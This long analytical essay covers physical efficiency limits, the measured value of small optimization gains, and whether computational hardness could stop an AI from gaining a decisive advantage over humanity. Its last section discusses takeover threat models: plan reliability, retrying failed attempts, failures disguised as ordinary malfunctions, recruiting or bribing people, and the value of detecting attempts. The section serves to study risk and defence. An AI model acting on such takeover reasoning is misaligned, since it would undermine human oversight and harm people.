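| There is only one disc | 64% with two, 66.7% with very many | Theory and a small smoke-tunnel test |
| The disc stays in place | 76.4% on average | Theory only |
| The wind can flow freely around the rotor | Rises as the rotor fills more of the channel | Theory and simulations |

The first result comes from Liew, Heck and Howland (2024), in *Unified Momentum Model for Rotor Aerodynamics Across Operating Regimes*, and adds only 1% to the Betz limit. Newman (1986), in *Multiple Actuator-Disc Theory for Wind Turbines*, derived the limit for $n$ discs of equal size, one behind another, as

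$$\frac{8n(n+1)}{3(2n+1)^2}.$$

With two discs, the front one captures 51.2% and the rear one only 12.8%. Adding a second rotor therefore yields just 8% more power than one ideal rotor, and Newman warned that the cost of adding more might outweigh the gain.

In *Theoretical framework to surpass the Betz limit using unsteady fluid mechanics*, Dabiri (2019) calculated the 76.4% figure for a rotor that moves back and forth along the wind. The calculation relies on several approximations, and Dabiri only speculated about what such a machine might look like. The last row matters mainly for tidal turbines, because the sides of a narrow channel keep water from spreading around the rotor. *An analytical model for rotors in confined flow across operating regimes* (2026) reproduces the resulting rise in power.

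Some turbine designs appear to exceed the Betz limit of 59.3% only because the captured power is divided by too low a figure for the available wind power. Broberg and colleagues calculate that two turbines in a row could capture 72.7% of the wind's energy, but they count only the wind aimed at the front rotor, and the rear rotor's area is about 55% larger. Measured against the larger area, the pair captures about 47%, less than one ideal rotor of that size would. *Power Coefficient for Large Wind Turbines Considering Wind Gradient Along Height* (2025) finds a limit 8.7% above Betz for some sites where wind speed rises steeply with height. It applies the Betz limit to every horizontal slice of the rotor, then divides the total by the power of wind at the hub's height. The excess comes from stronger wind at the top of the rotor, and the turbine still captures no more than 59.3% of the energy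 available.

### Limits that every design must obey

Whether a new kind of device can pass a limit depends on what the limit's proof assumes. Betz assumed a single disc, and Shockley and Queisser assumed a single band gap, but Carnot's argument covers every heat engine. If an engine did better than $1-T_c/T_h$, its output could drive an ideal heat pump that returned more heat to the hot side than the engine had taken from it. Heat would then flow from cold to hot with no outside work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Similarly, a motor that produced more energy than it used would violate the conservation of energy. Shannon's counting argument applies to every code for a given channel, including codes not yet invented.

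A designer close to one of these limits can still do better by changing the task. Carnot's limit depends on the two temperatures, so materials that withstand hotter gas raise it. A fuel cell turns fuel into electricity without a heat engine, so Carnot's limit doesn't apply to it. An engineer who can't improve a code can add a second antenna at each end of the link, which can as much as double the capacity. An electric heater already turns all of its electricity into heat, but a heat pump can warm the same house with a third of the electricity by bringing in heat from outside.

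### Cost, scale and speed

A wind turbine that is close to the Betz limit on efficiency can still produce more power if it is larger or stands in a windier place. *International Energy Agency 22 MW Offshore Reference Wind Turbine* (Zahle, Barlas and colleagues, 2024) describes a turbine with a rotor 284 metres in diameter, compared with about 240 metres for the 15-megawatt reference turbine. The larger rotor meets 40% more wind, which is about twice the gain from bringing the smaller one up to the Betz limit. The wind's power also grows with the cube of its speed, so moving a turbine from a site with winds of 8 metres a second to one with 10 nearly doubles the power available. *Power Coefficient for Large Wind Turbines* reports that typical offshore turbines have reached 8 to 12 megawatts, compared with about 0.2 megawatts for turbines in the 1990s. Nearly all of that increase came from size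 and better sites, because the Betz limit left little room to improve efficiency.

Mass-produced devices also lag behind laboratory records. PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* gives 35.5% for the record cell, 34.3% for a much larger tandem cell and 31.4% for the better of two complete modules. If every module matched the record cell, output would rise by 13% without any new physics. Panels can also become cheaper without becoming more efficient, and neither the Shockley-Queisser limit nor the Carnot limit sets a minimum price.

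A faster designer could also reach the same limits sooner. GE, which makes gas turbines, says that raising a power plant's efficiency by 1% normally takes ten years of development. The efficiency record has risen faster than that, from 60.75% in 2011 (*Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant*, 2011) to 64.18% in 2024. AI might shorten the design work, as Google reports it has for chip layouts, but somebody still has to build and test each turbine. To test one model, GE's engineers fitted about 5,000 instruments to the turbine and another 2,000 to a separate compressor test rig, according to GE Reports.

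## What are small improvements in optimization worth?

A plan that is a few percent closer to the optimum often saves very little, because costs tend to change slowly near their minimum. But even 1% of a very large budget is a lot of money, and some organizations save hundreds of millions of dollars a year through better routes and schedules. Most of these savings come from replacing manual methods or older algorithms, and closing the remaining gap to the optimum usually adds much less.

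### Flat optima

A shop sells 1,000 boxes of paper a year. Each delivery costs \$20, whatever its size, and storing a box for a year costs \$4. If the shop orders $Q$ boxes at a time, it needs $1{,}000/Q$ deliveries a year and has $Q/2$ boxes in store on average, so its yearly cost in dollars is

$$\frac{20\times 1{,}000}{Q}+\frac{4Q}{2}.$$

The cheapest order size, $Q^*$, is 100 boxes, where deliveries and storage cost \$200 each. An order of 150 boxes raises the storage cost to \$300 but lowers the delivery cost to \$133. The total rises from \$400 to \$433, or 8.3%, although the order is 50% too large. For any demand and prices, the cost relative to the minimum is

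$$\frac12\left(\frac{Q}{Q^*}+\frac{Q^*}{Q}\right).$$

| Order size | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 10% too large | 0.5% |
| 50% too large | 8.3% |
| Twice or half the best size | 25% |
| Five times the best size | 160% |

The shop doesn't need an accurate forecast either. The best order size grows with the square root of demand, so a forecast of twice the true demand makes orders 41% too large and adds only 6.1% to the cost. These percentages leave out the price of the paper. If a box costs \$20, the extra \$33 is less than 0.2% of the shop's total spending on paper.

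Other smooth costs behave the same way. The slope is zero at the minimum, so a small error $e$ in the choice adds a cost roughly proportional to $e^2$. Halving the error removes about three quarters of the extra cost, and a planner who is already close has little left to gain.

The optimum isn't flat if it lies at a hard limit, so even small shortfalls matter. A ferry that charges \$50 a car earns most when it is full and loses \$50 for each empty space. Going past a limit can be worse, since a driver who reaches the dock a minute late may miss the ferry and lose a whole day.

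### Delivery routes

The delivery company UPS has about 55,000 drivers in the United States, each with 140 to 160 stops a day. They used to start from a standard route for their area and adjust it by judgement, but a program called ORION now chooses the order of stops. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, estimate that ORION saves 100 million miles and \$300 million to \$400 million a year. The distance saved is only about 7 miles per driver per day. The money saved is 0.5% to 0.7% of the company's revenue in 2015, but equals 6% to 8% of its net profit that year, before tax on the saving.

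The first version failed because its routes, though cheaper on paper, changed from day to day and didn't match how the van was loaded, so drivers lost time looking for packages. It also sent drivers to businesses near the end of the day, when they were supposed to be collecting packages there. The team then added penalties for straying too far from the standard route, for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. These changes made the routes longer than the original problem required, but drivers could use them.

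Much of the work went into data. Commercial maps were not accurate enough, so UPS corrected them with GPS positions from its vans and drivers' handheld computers. Preparing one route took an average of six working days, and 700 people worked full time on the rollout. Developing and deploying ORION cost \$295 million, and by December 2015 it had saved \$320 million.

### Buying back television channels

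In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcasting rights from television stations to sell the frequencies to mobile internet companies. It offered the stations lower and lower prices. A station that refused an offer stayed on the air, but the FCC had to fit it into the remaining channels without causing interference.

Before the FCC lowered its offer to a station, a program checked whether that station could still fit alongside those that had already refused offers, which is an NP-hard problem. If the program found no arrangement within a minute, the offer stopped falling and the FCC risked paying too much.

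The FCC used SATFC, a set of eight satisfiability solvers tuned for this task. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017) uses simulated national auctions to compare SATFC with PicoSAT, a standard solver, and with a greedy method that looks for a free channel without moving any other station.

| Program | Checks solved | Cost to the FCC | Broadcasting value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATFC | 99.90% | 1 | 1 |
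| PicoSAT | 99.77% | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| Greedy | 98.03% | 3.55 | 2.85 |

The last two columns are relative to SATFC. PicoSAT solved nearly as many checks but raised the cost by half, because most checks are easy and each failure on a hard one can fix a station's price at a high level. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, by Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues, reports later simulations in which the best standard solver raised the cost by 22% to 45%.

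The percentages are more useful than the dollar figures, because the 2017 simulated auctions paid stations about \$2 billion with SATFC, whereas the FCC paid them \$10.05 billion. The simulations also assume that owners accept any offer above what their station is worth to them, which may not hold for owners of several stations.

The researchers could calculate the optimum only for a smaller problem around New York. There, an auction using SATFC lost 4.8% more broadcasting value than the best arrangement. But the standard auction design that guarantees the best arrangement would have paid stations about a third more, so the FCC might not have wanted the optimum even if it could have computed it.

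### Scheduling power plants

Every day, grid operators decide which power plants will run in each hour of the next day. Plants cost money to start, and many can't run below a minimum output, so the scheduling problem is an integer program. Operators used to solve it by Lagrangian relaxation, which sets a price for electricity in each hour, schedules each plant separately at those prices and then repairs the combined schedule. US operators began switching to general integer-programming solvers in 2005.

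Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren compared the two methods on a simplified model of New England's 276 generating units in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*. Eleven schedules from the older method cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more than the optimum. The study's version of the older method was not finely tuned, so operators may have gained less than this from switching.

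At MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, a day's schedule cost around \$50 million in the test cases of *A Tight Configuration-Component Based Hybrid Model for Combined-Cycle Units* (2017). If the New England percentages applied there, the switch would save roughly \$100 million to \$330 million a year.

Closing the remaining gap would be worth less. MISO allows 20 minutes for the calculation and accepts a schedule with a proven gap below 1%, according to *A Configuration Based Pumped Storage Hydro Model in MISO Day-Ahead Market* (2020). In that paper's tests, a newer solver reached a gap of 0.11% in the time allowed. Eliminating that 0.11% would save at most \$20 million a year, and possibly nothing, because the schedule may already have been optimal.

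Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson (2018), in *On MIP Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem*, cite an estimate that the switch saves \$5 billion a year across the country. That seems too much to come from better solutions alone. For a 1.82% saving to equal \$5 billion, the schedules would have to cost about \$275 billion a year, 15 times as much as MISO's. The estimate may include other benefits, such as more realistic models of complicated plants.

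The choice between schedules of almost equal total cost can still matter a lot to individual plant owners. In the New England test, even the schedule only 0.53% above the optimum changed the earnings of 112 units. In *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs show that some pricing rules limit these shifts, while others allow large ones. An owner who can influence which schedule the operator picks might therefore profit without making the system any cheaper. They also mention a related abuse in California, where JP Morgan exploited the extra payments that protect plants from losses and later agreed to a \$410 million settlement.

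### Kidney exchange

People who want to give a kidney to a relative are often incompatible with that relative. Kidney exchange programmes arrange swaps, in which each donor gives to another donor's relative. Suppose there are four incompatible donor-relative pairs, A, B, C and D, and the only possible swaps are A with B, B with C, and C with D. Matching B with C first leads to only two transplants, because A and D then have no one to swap with. Matching A with B and C with D leads to four.

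In kidney exchange, a slightly better plan can save a life by adding one more transplant. Finding the largest number of transplants is NP-hard once three-way exchanges are allowed, but in 2007 David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm found optimal solutions for simulated cases with 10,000 patient-donor pairs. Real programmes are usually much smaller, so a better solver could add transplants mainly by planning for pairs that haven't joined yet.

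Getting more hospitals to take part in a national programme could help far more. In 2019 Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues estimated that fixing failures in the American system would increase transplants through kidney exchange by 30% to 63%. A main failure was that many hospitals arranged exchanges only among their own patients.

### Google's data centres

When a computer in a data centre runs out of memory, it can't accept another job, even if its processors are partly idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing which machine should receive each job, which replaced a rule written by Google's engineers. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that the formula had been running for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources compared with the old rule. A gain of 0.7% is worth about \$70 million for every \$10 billion a company spends on computing.

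A large improvement to one step saves little time overall if the other steps take most of the time. In another 2025 result, AlphaEvolve made an important matrix calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This reduced total training time by only 1%, which implies the calculation took up about a twentieth of it.

### Three sources of gain

The table groups these cases by what the new method replaced, and adds the earlier experiments on tours drawn by eye.

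| Source of gain | Case | Size of gain | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing manual practice | Tours of more than 70 stops | About 10% shorter | Psychologists |
| Replacing manual practice | UPS routes | About 7 miles per driver per day | UPS |
| Replacing another algorithm | FCC auction | 18% to 31% cheaper | Designers of the auction and solver |
| Replacing another algorithm | Power plants in New England | 0.5% to 1.8% cheaper | Academics and a regulator |
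| Replacing another algorithm | Google's data centres | 0.7% more usable computing | Google |
| Closing the last gap | Power plants at MISO | At most 0.1% cheaper | Researchers using a MISO test case |
| Closing the last gap | Television stations near New York | Nearly 5% less value lost | Designers of the auction and solver |

Gains usually shrink as the method being replaced gets better. But in the FCC auction, a single failed check could raise the price of a station by a large amount, so a solver with a slightly higher success rate could bring a much better result.

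### Who reports the savings

Many of the largest figures come from organizations with a reason to present them favorably. Five UPS employees wrote the ORION paper, which was an entry for the Franz Edelman Award, a prize for operations research (the use of mathematics to improve practical decisions). The finance group that checked the savings was outside the project but also part of UPS. FreightWaves' *FreightTech 25* gives a similar figure of 6 to 8 miles per route per day, but that also came from UPS.

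MISO won the same award. INFORMS, the society that awards it, put the region's savings at \$2.1 billion to \$3.0 billion for 2007 to 2010, based on MISO's own annual study. Better optimization accounts for only part of such totals. For 2011, MISO claimed savings of \$2.2 billion to \$2.7 billion, of which \$426 million to \$470 million came from choosing which plants to run and how much they produce, according to Windpower Engineering's *MISO delivers billions in benefits to region*. Most of the rest came from other benefits, such as improved reliability.

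Award entries also overstate what a typical project achieves, since organizations rarely enter their failures. An earlier UPS project failed because of poor deployment, so UPS monitored ORION's rollout closely.

Savings also depend on whether people follow the plan, and following it exactly isn't always best. Holland and colleagues admit that some drivers can still do better than ORION. Jack Levis, who led the project, told Transport Topics that drivers and the program do better together than either does alone (*UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*).

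### From savings to a lasting lead

An agent that optimizes better than its rivals can earn a steady income, but the headroom limits how much it can gain from any one problem. Still, a small saving can raise profits considerably. A firm that spends \$95 for every \$100 of sales makes 19% more profit if it cuts its costs by 1%. But turning this into dominance would be slow. If the extra profit lets the firm grow by 5.95% a year while a rival of the same initial size grows by 5%, the firm would take 77 years to become twice as large as its rival.

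Rivals may also catch up long before then. UPS's main competitor, FedEx, has used its own route-planning system since 2008, according to Market Realist's *ORION* (2016). When several firms have similar tools, competition tends to make them pass much of the saving on to customers as lower prices.

An algorithm may be easier to copy than the work needed to put it to use. UPS keeps the details of ORION secret, but a rival could write or buy another good routing program. The rival would have more trouble reproducing the corrected maps, the trained staff and the connections to other company software, which took UPS years to build. An AI that could do this work quickly would have a larger advantage than one that only found slightly shorter routes. Rivals with access to a similar AI could also copy such advantages more easily.

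A capable agent could also sell small improvements to many industries at once. The world economy produces more than \$100 trillion a year, so a 1% improvement everywhere would be worth over \$1 trillion a year. The share the agent's owner could keep would depend mainly on whether customers could get a similar service elsewhere. Even a small advantage could win most of the business in markets where the best bid takes the whole contract. In other markets, a quick and lasting lead would probably require products or abilities that rivals couldn't match at any price.

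## Does a decisive advantage over humanity require near-optimal plans?

A decisive advantage over humanity probably doesn't require near-optimal plans. An AI trying to prevail over humanity would need plans good enough to beat the opposition it met, and these could be far from the best possible. But planning better than people wouldn't guarantee success, because people start with far more resources and can use AI themselves. The outcome also depends on how much a better plan raises the chance of success, and on whether a planner can recover from its mistakes.

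### The argument from intractability

People who think that computational limits protect humanity reason roughly as follows:

1. An AI can gain a decisive advantage only by solving hard planning problems.
2. No efficient method solves these problems, even approximately.
3. No agent can therefore plan much better than people do.
4. A slightly better planner can't gain a decisive advantage.

Adams comes close to this view, arguing that stories about superintelligence usually assume the machine has godlike power over information and skip ahead to how it would act in the physical world. Adams holds that no computer can have such power because some problems are too hard, and that engineers could use hard problems to build safety barriers, as cryptographers do. None of this implies that people would plan about as well as an AI, so the third step needs separate support.

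*Complexity no Bar to AI* divides the argument that computational complexity limits AI into eight steps and finds the first five questionable or false. The eight-step version also assumes that if each AI has only small effects, all AIs together will too. Gwern doubts this because software can be copied. A world-champion Go player is one of millions of children who learn the game and needs 15 or more years of training, but anyone with the files can copy a Go program to another computer.

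### Avoiding the hard problems

An agent blocked by a hard problem can look for another route to its goal. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* accepts that a superintelligence might never crack the keys to someone's bitcoin wallet, but asks why that would matter if it could destroy the owner and the computer instead. The commenter concedes that developing the technology to do so might itself require an intractable amount of trial and error, but thinks this is unlikely because people design engines and processors without testing every possible design.

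Some technologies depend on calculations that no computer can do exactly. On a grid with 10 points in each direction, the quantum state of 28 electrons has about $10^{84}$ components, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations that run in polynomial time, but these can be too inaccurate to design a new material with confidence, so laboratories still test the candidates. A plan that needed such a design to work without testing could fail however capable the planner was.

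Proving that one plan is infeasible doesn't rule out any other plan, but the claim that a superintelligence would think of something isn't evidence that a feasible plan exists.

### How hard are the relevant problems?

The inapproximability theorems concern worst-case instances, and nobody has shown that the strategic problems an AI would face are among them. Those problems could still be hard. A complexity theorist posting as lazygraduatestudent told Gwern that many problems are hard in practice and also have theoretical reasons to be hard, and gave the example of predicting how the world would respond to an AI's political manoeuvres, which they said might be fundamentally impossible.

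In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace discussed how headroom, the room to do better than people, varies between tasks. An AI can't do much better at noughts and crosses, which people already play perfectly, or at designing forks, since existing forks already provide most of the value a fork can have. It may also gain little where improvement quickly becomes intractable, as in long-range weather forecasting. There is probably much more headroom in tasks that people do inefficiently, such as mental arithmetic, and in those where thinking speed limits output. Grace guessed that the tasks that matter have a lot of headroom, but didn't consider this obvious.

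### Hard for everyone, but not equally hard

The argument's weakest step is inferring from "no agent can find the optimum" that "all agents do about equally well". lazygraduatestudent gives the example of working out who would win from a random Go position, and by how much, if both sides played perfectly. A quantum computer the size of the galaxy might not solve one instance before the end of the universe. But a program can beat people decisively at Go without solving it, because people can't solve it either.

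Gwern objected that this reply still allows a sceptic to say that everyone is equally powerful, since nobody can solve the hard problem. But planners under the same limit can still differ in ability, as in the earlier example of two planners with the same 1,000-clause formula. Go programs beat professionals, though both face the same enormous tree of possible moves. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that, to defeat humanity, robots would need only better imperfect heuristics than people have, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly.

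Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that anyone can confidently predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a person, without being able to predict its moves. They expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity in the same way, by a route nobody can name in advance. But the prediction about Stockfish rests on many thousands of games that began with equal pieces, and no such record exists for a conflict between an AI and humanity.

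People might at least be able to understand an AI's plans. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and lazygraduatestudent suggested by analogy that a person could follow any superintelligent reasoning if it were slowed down enough, say by a factor of a million. An hour of the AI's thought would then take 114 years to follow. Gwern replied that the person would also need enough memory, and that such a delay makes the understanding useless for controlling the AI.

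### Three kinds of payoff

Whether a small lead in planning matters depends on how results translate into success.

| Payoff | Example | Value of a plan just short of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Raising enough money to rent a data centre | Full value, if it clears the threshold |
| Contest | Winning an election or a war | Depends on the rivals' plans |
| All or nothing | Guessing a secret key | None |

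When success depends on meeting a fixed threshold, exceeding it adds nothing. If an AI needs \$10 million to rent computers, a plan that earns \$12 million works as well as one that earns \$15 million. A good enough plan may therefore be sufficient even if the AI has no lead over people.

In a contest, the value of a plan depends on how it compares with the opponent's. A common model, due to the economist Gordon Tullock, gives a side of strength $x$ a chance of beating a side of strength $y$ equal to

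$$\frac{x^r}{x^r+y^r}.$$

The exponent $r$ measures how reliably the stronger side wins. With a low $r$, luck decides most contests, and with a high $r$, even a slight lead usually decides them.

| $r$ | Chance of winning with 5% more strength | Chance of winning with half the strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 33% |
| 5 | 56% | 3% |
| 20 | 73% | One in a million |

A high $r$ therefore favours a slightly better planner only if the two sides are otherwise about equal. Suppose a side's strength is its resources multiplied by its skill in using them. An AI with 5% more skill but 10% fewer resources than humanity is then the weaker side, and at $r=20$ it wins about a quarter of the time. An AI with 1% of humanity's resources must use them 100 times as effectively to have an even chance, whatever the value of $r$.

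Repetition also magnifies an edge. A player with a 51.2% chance of winning each round, as in the first row, has only a 60% chance of winning a majority of 101 rounds but a 99% chance of winning a majority of 10,001. With a larger edge, far fewer rounds are enough. *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses ratings to estimate that the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo would have won 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and so 99.8% of five-game matches. The calculation ignores draws and assumes that ratings of programs and people are on the same scale, which is doubtful because programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs.

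### Secret keys

The best examples for the intractability argument are tasks where a nearly correct answer doesn't help, such as guessing a 128-bit encryption key. A guess with 127 of the 128 bits right doesn't decrypt the data. The key has $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values, and trying them all at a quintillion guesses a second would take about 11 trillion years. A machine a billion times faster would still need about 11,000 years.

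Such a barrier holds only while near misses are useless. If the lock's timing or power use reveals whether each bit is right, an attacker can find the key one bit at a time in about 128 guesses. A flaw in the encryption method can also make the search much shorter, as it did in the attack on HAWK.

An attacker may not need the key to read encrypted messages. lazygraduatestudent imagined two devices that run only a text editor and encryption, joined by a wire, so that reading the messages would require breaking the encryption or getting physical access to one of the devices. Gwern answered that spies already obtain encrypted messages by attacking the devices at either end, and that an AI might record the sound of the keyboard. lazygraduatestudent treated these attacks as things to prevent, which Gwern compared to telling investors to buy low and sell high.

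Both were partly right. Cryptography can keep a secret from an opponent of any intelligence if people choose a sound method and protect the devices. But a society also depends on many things that cryptography cannot protect, such as the judgement of the people who hold the keys. Adams acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to turn cryptography's guarantees into equivalent ones for AI safety.

### Plans with many steps

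Small differences in the reliability of each step can matter a great deal in a long plan. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and the chance of success at each step doesn't depend on the others.

| Plan | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20 steps, each 95% reliable | 36% |
| 20 steps, each 99% reliable | 82% |
| 10 steps, each 95% reliable | 60% |
| 20 steps, each 95% reliable, one retry per step | 95% |

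A planner that is 99% reliable at each step is more than twice as likely to complete the plan as one that is 95% reliable. This undermines the claim that slightly better planning produces only slightly better results. But elaborate takeover plans are still risky, since even the better planner fails nearly a fifth of the time. A capable planner would therefore look for shorter plans, and for steps it could repeat if they failed.

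A planner may also be able to repeat the whole plan. With a 36% chance each time, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds 89% of the time. But a failed attempt may alert the defenders. If each failure halves the chance of the next attempt, the chance of ever succeeding is only 56%, even with unlimited attempts. If the first failure leads people to shut the AI down, the overall chance stays at 36%.

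Commenters under *10 quick takes about AGI* disagreed about how much these limits help. One said that even a superintelligence would need trials and feedback to develop some technologies, but could get them quickly and with far fewer attempts than people need. Another replied that in the usual story the AI succeeds on its first attempt, and that exaggerating the danger this way could lead people to dismiss workable methods of control. On either view, detecting failed attempts is valuable, because people can respond only to those they notice.

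Humanity also might not survive even one failure to control an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that engineers normally learn from failures, but that nobody could learn from one that let an AI take over. An AI might survive several failures of its own if each looked like an ordinary malfunction.

### Planning years ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI may surpass people in many technical fields, but doubt that it would be much better at long-term strategy. They distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or software, from strategies that can be judged only by their results over years. Because the world is chaotic, they argue, even the most sophisticated forecasts do no better than a simple rule of thumb when they look far enough ahead. They therefore expect AI to have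 a large advantage over human engineers but a much smaller one over human chief executives.

They illustrate this with a chess program that sacrifices its queen. The only full explanation of the move may be an enormous tree of replies and counter-replies. If a business strategy could only be explained this way, a company's board would have to follow it on trust for years. The strategy would also be fragile, because business involves events that nobody can foresee.

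Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. This is weak evidence about AI because boards also choose executives for experience and connections, and because scores that compare people with one another reveal little about a mind well outside the human range.

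Sotala gives some reasons to expect more from better forecasting. In a large forecasting tournament that Sotala describes, the best forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably didn't weigh vastly more factors than the rest. According to research Sotala cites, people can mentally simulate only about three causes at once, whereas computer models can include thousands of variables. The forecasters couldn't foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the consequences of such an event can be much easier to predict once it has happened.

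These claims are compatible. The advantage of a better forecaster may disappear at some horizon, but that horizon could be further away for an AI than for people. The tournament doesn't show how much further. Any planner with useful feedback can also revise its plan, so an AI doesn't need to foresee every event. A reader's comment under Barak and Edelman's essay adds that their argument has to cover every long-range strategy, because an AI needs only one that works.

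Their essay also suggests why long-term planning may be hard to learn. If an AI is rewarded only at the end of a task and has a 5% chance of reaching a dead end at each step, it finishes 36% of 20-step tasks but only 0.6% of 100-step tasks. Chess programs can return to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can reset a company or a country. Training on records, simulations and shorter tasks may avoid part of this problem. The two-day programming contest that OpenAI's system won in 2026 shows that AI can sustain a plan for longer than a chess game, though two days is much shorter than a decade.

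### One mind against a society

Human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation, according to AI Impacts. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Even with help from the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to build the first atomic bombs. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

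This is a good objection to stories about a single, slightly superhuman mind. It applies much less to many copies working together, as the AI Impacts essay acknowledges. The essay also suggests that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. The relevant comparison is therefore between all the AI labour under common control and all the people and machines opposing it.

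In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) questions whether AI could improve itself fast enough to leave everyone else far behind. One reason is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad calls this difficulty "a feature of problems, not agents", so AI researchers would face it too. Bottlenecks can also slow progress, as when AlphaEvolve sped up one step of Gemini's training but barely reduced the total training time.

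*Complexity no Bar to AI* discusses a stronger version of this argument by the writer Ramez Naam. If the effort of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only $\sqrt2$ times as intelligent as them, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent mind, then spend more computing power on improvements.

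Slower improvement makes a sudden, enormous lead less likely, but an AI could still get moderately ahead. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Rivals face the same diminishing returns, so the leader doesn't automatically lose its place. But the gap may close if the leader's progress slows while rivals copy its existing ideas.

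### The conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that better technology and cunning can sometimes let a small force conquer millions of people, even if its lead in both is moderate and it knows little about its opponents at first. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor in 1532.

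Neither Cortés nor Pizarro had a near-optimal plan. Cortés lost hundreds of soldiers while fleeing the Aztec capital in 1520, and Pizarro's first two expeditions turned back. Both could try again because their opponents couldn't reach Spain, which supplied new men, horses and weapons.

The analogy has several weaknesses. Tens of thousands of local allies fought beside Cortés, and smallpox killed an Aztec emperor and a large part of the population. The Incas had just fought a civil war. The Spaniards also brought steel and horses, which their opponents couldn't quickly match. Technology and disease may therefore explain the conquests better than planning does. Failed expeditions are also less famous. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland through Florida, and only four survived.

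The most useful lesson from these cases is that an empire's total population was a poor measure of the force it could bring against an invader, because much of that population was sick, divided or willing to change sides. An AI might likewise recruit people instead of fighting all of them. Its chances would then depend on how well people could recognize what was happening and act together, and we can't infer that from the sixteenth-century cases.

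### Chess at odds

Chess games with handicaps test more cleanly whether skill can make up for missing resources. In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, with a different handicap in each, such as a missing pawn. Komodo won one game and drew three. But in 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat it 5–1 when it started every game without a knight. Newer programs based on Leela Chess Zero, trained specifically for such handicaps, have beaten grandmasters in fast games when starting without a knight, and many strong amateurs when starting without a queen.

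Odds games, in which one side starts with less material, are direct evidence that a player can win from a theoretically lost position. A chess program that starts without its queen would lose to perfect play. It can beat people only because they make mistakes, so its best strategy against them differs from the best strategy against a perfect player. It does best by keeping the position complicated, even with moves that a perfect player would exploit.

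Handicap chess games also show that enough extra material beats a large lead in skill, especially when people have time to think. Nobody knows what handicap would correspond to an AI's position against humanity. The comparison could overstate an AI's chances, because a chess program knows every rule and can practise millions of times, which an AI planning a takeover can't. It could also understate them, because an AI might bribe people or invent new technology, and a chess program has no similar options.

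### Defenders with AI

Chess rules also forbid players to consult a computer, whereas defenders in the real world would use every tool they had. Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people assisted by AI systems with only short-term goals. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. If most of AI's power lies in short-term tasks, the two firms would be nearly equal. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They think it is better to measure power, the ability to change one's environment, than intelligence.

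Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology* disputes both predictions. If either proved wrong, AI would have an advantage in a skill that is useful in a struggle for power.

People with tools may be slower than an AI that acts alone. AI Impacts notes that someone who can multiply quickly in their head does so more often than someone who has to take out a calculator. The delay hardly matters for a single large decision, so an AI acting alone would gain most in fast exchanges, such as an attack on computer networks, and least in slow projects where people have time to check its rivals' work.

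The structure of the conflict can favour either side. If defenders have to protect 100 systems and each has a 99% chance of holding, all of them hold only 37% of the time, and an attacker may need just one way in. But taking over requires more than breaking into one system. If the attacker's plan has 20 steps and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each one, they stop the plan 64% of the time. Barak and Edelman suggest that people could use AI to write far more software with mathematical proofs of its security, which would also protect against human attackers.

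This defence requires AI systems that do what the defenders want. If the defenders' systems shared the attacker's goals, or the attacker could take control of them, adding more of them would weaken the defence. AI Impacts similarly argues that people have reason to hire other workers over an AI whose values they can't verify, even if the AI performs well.

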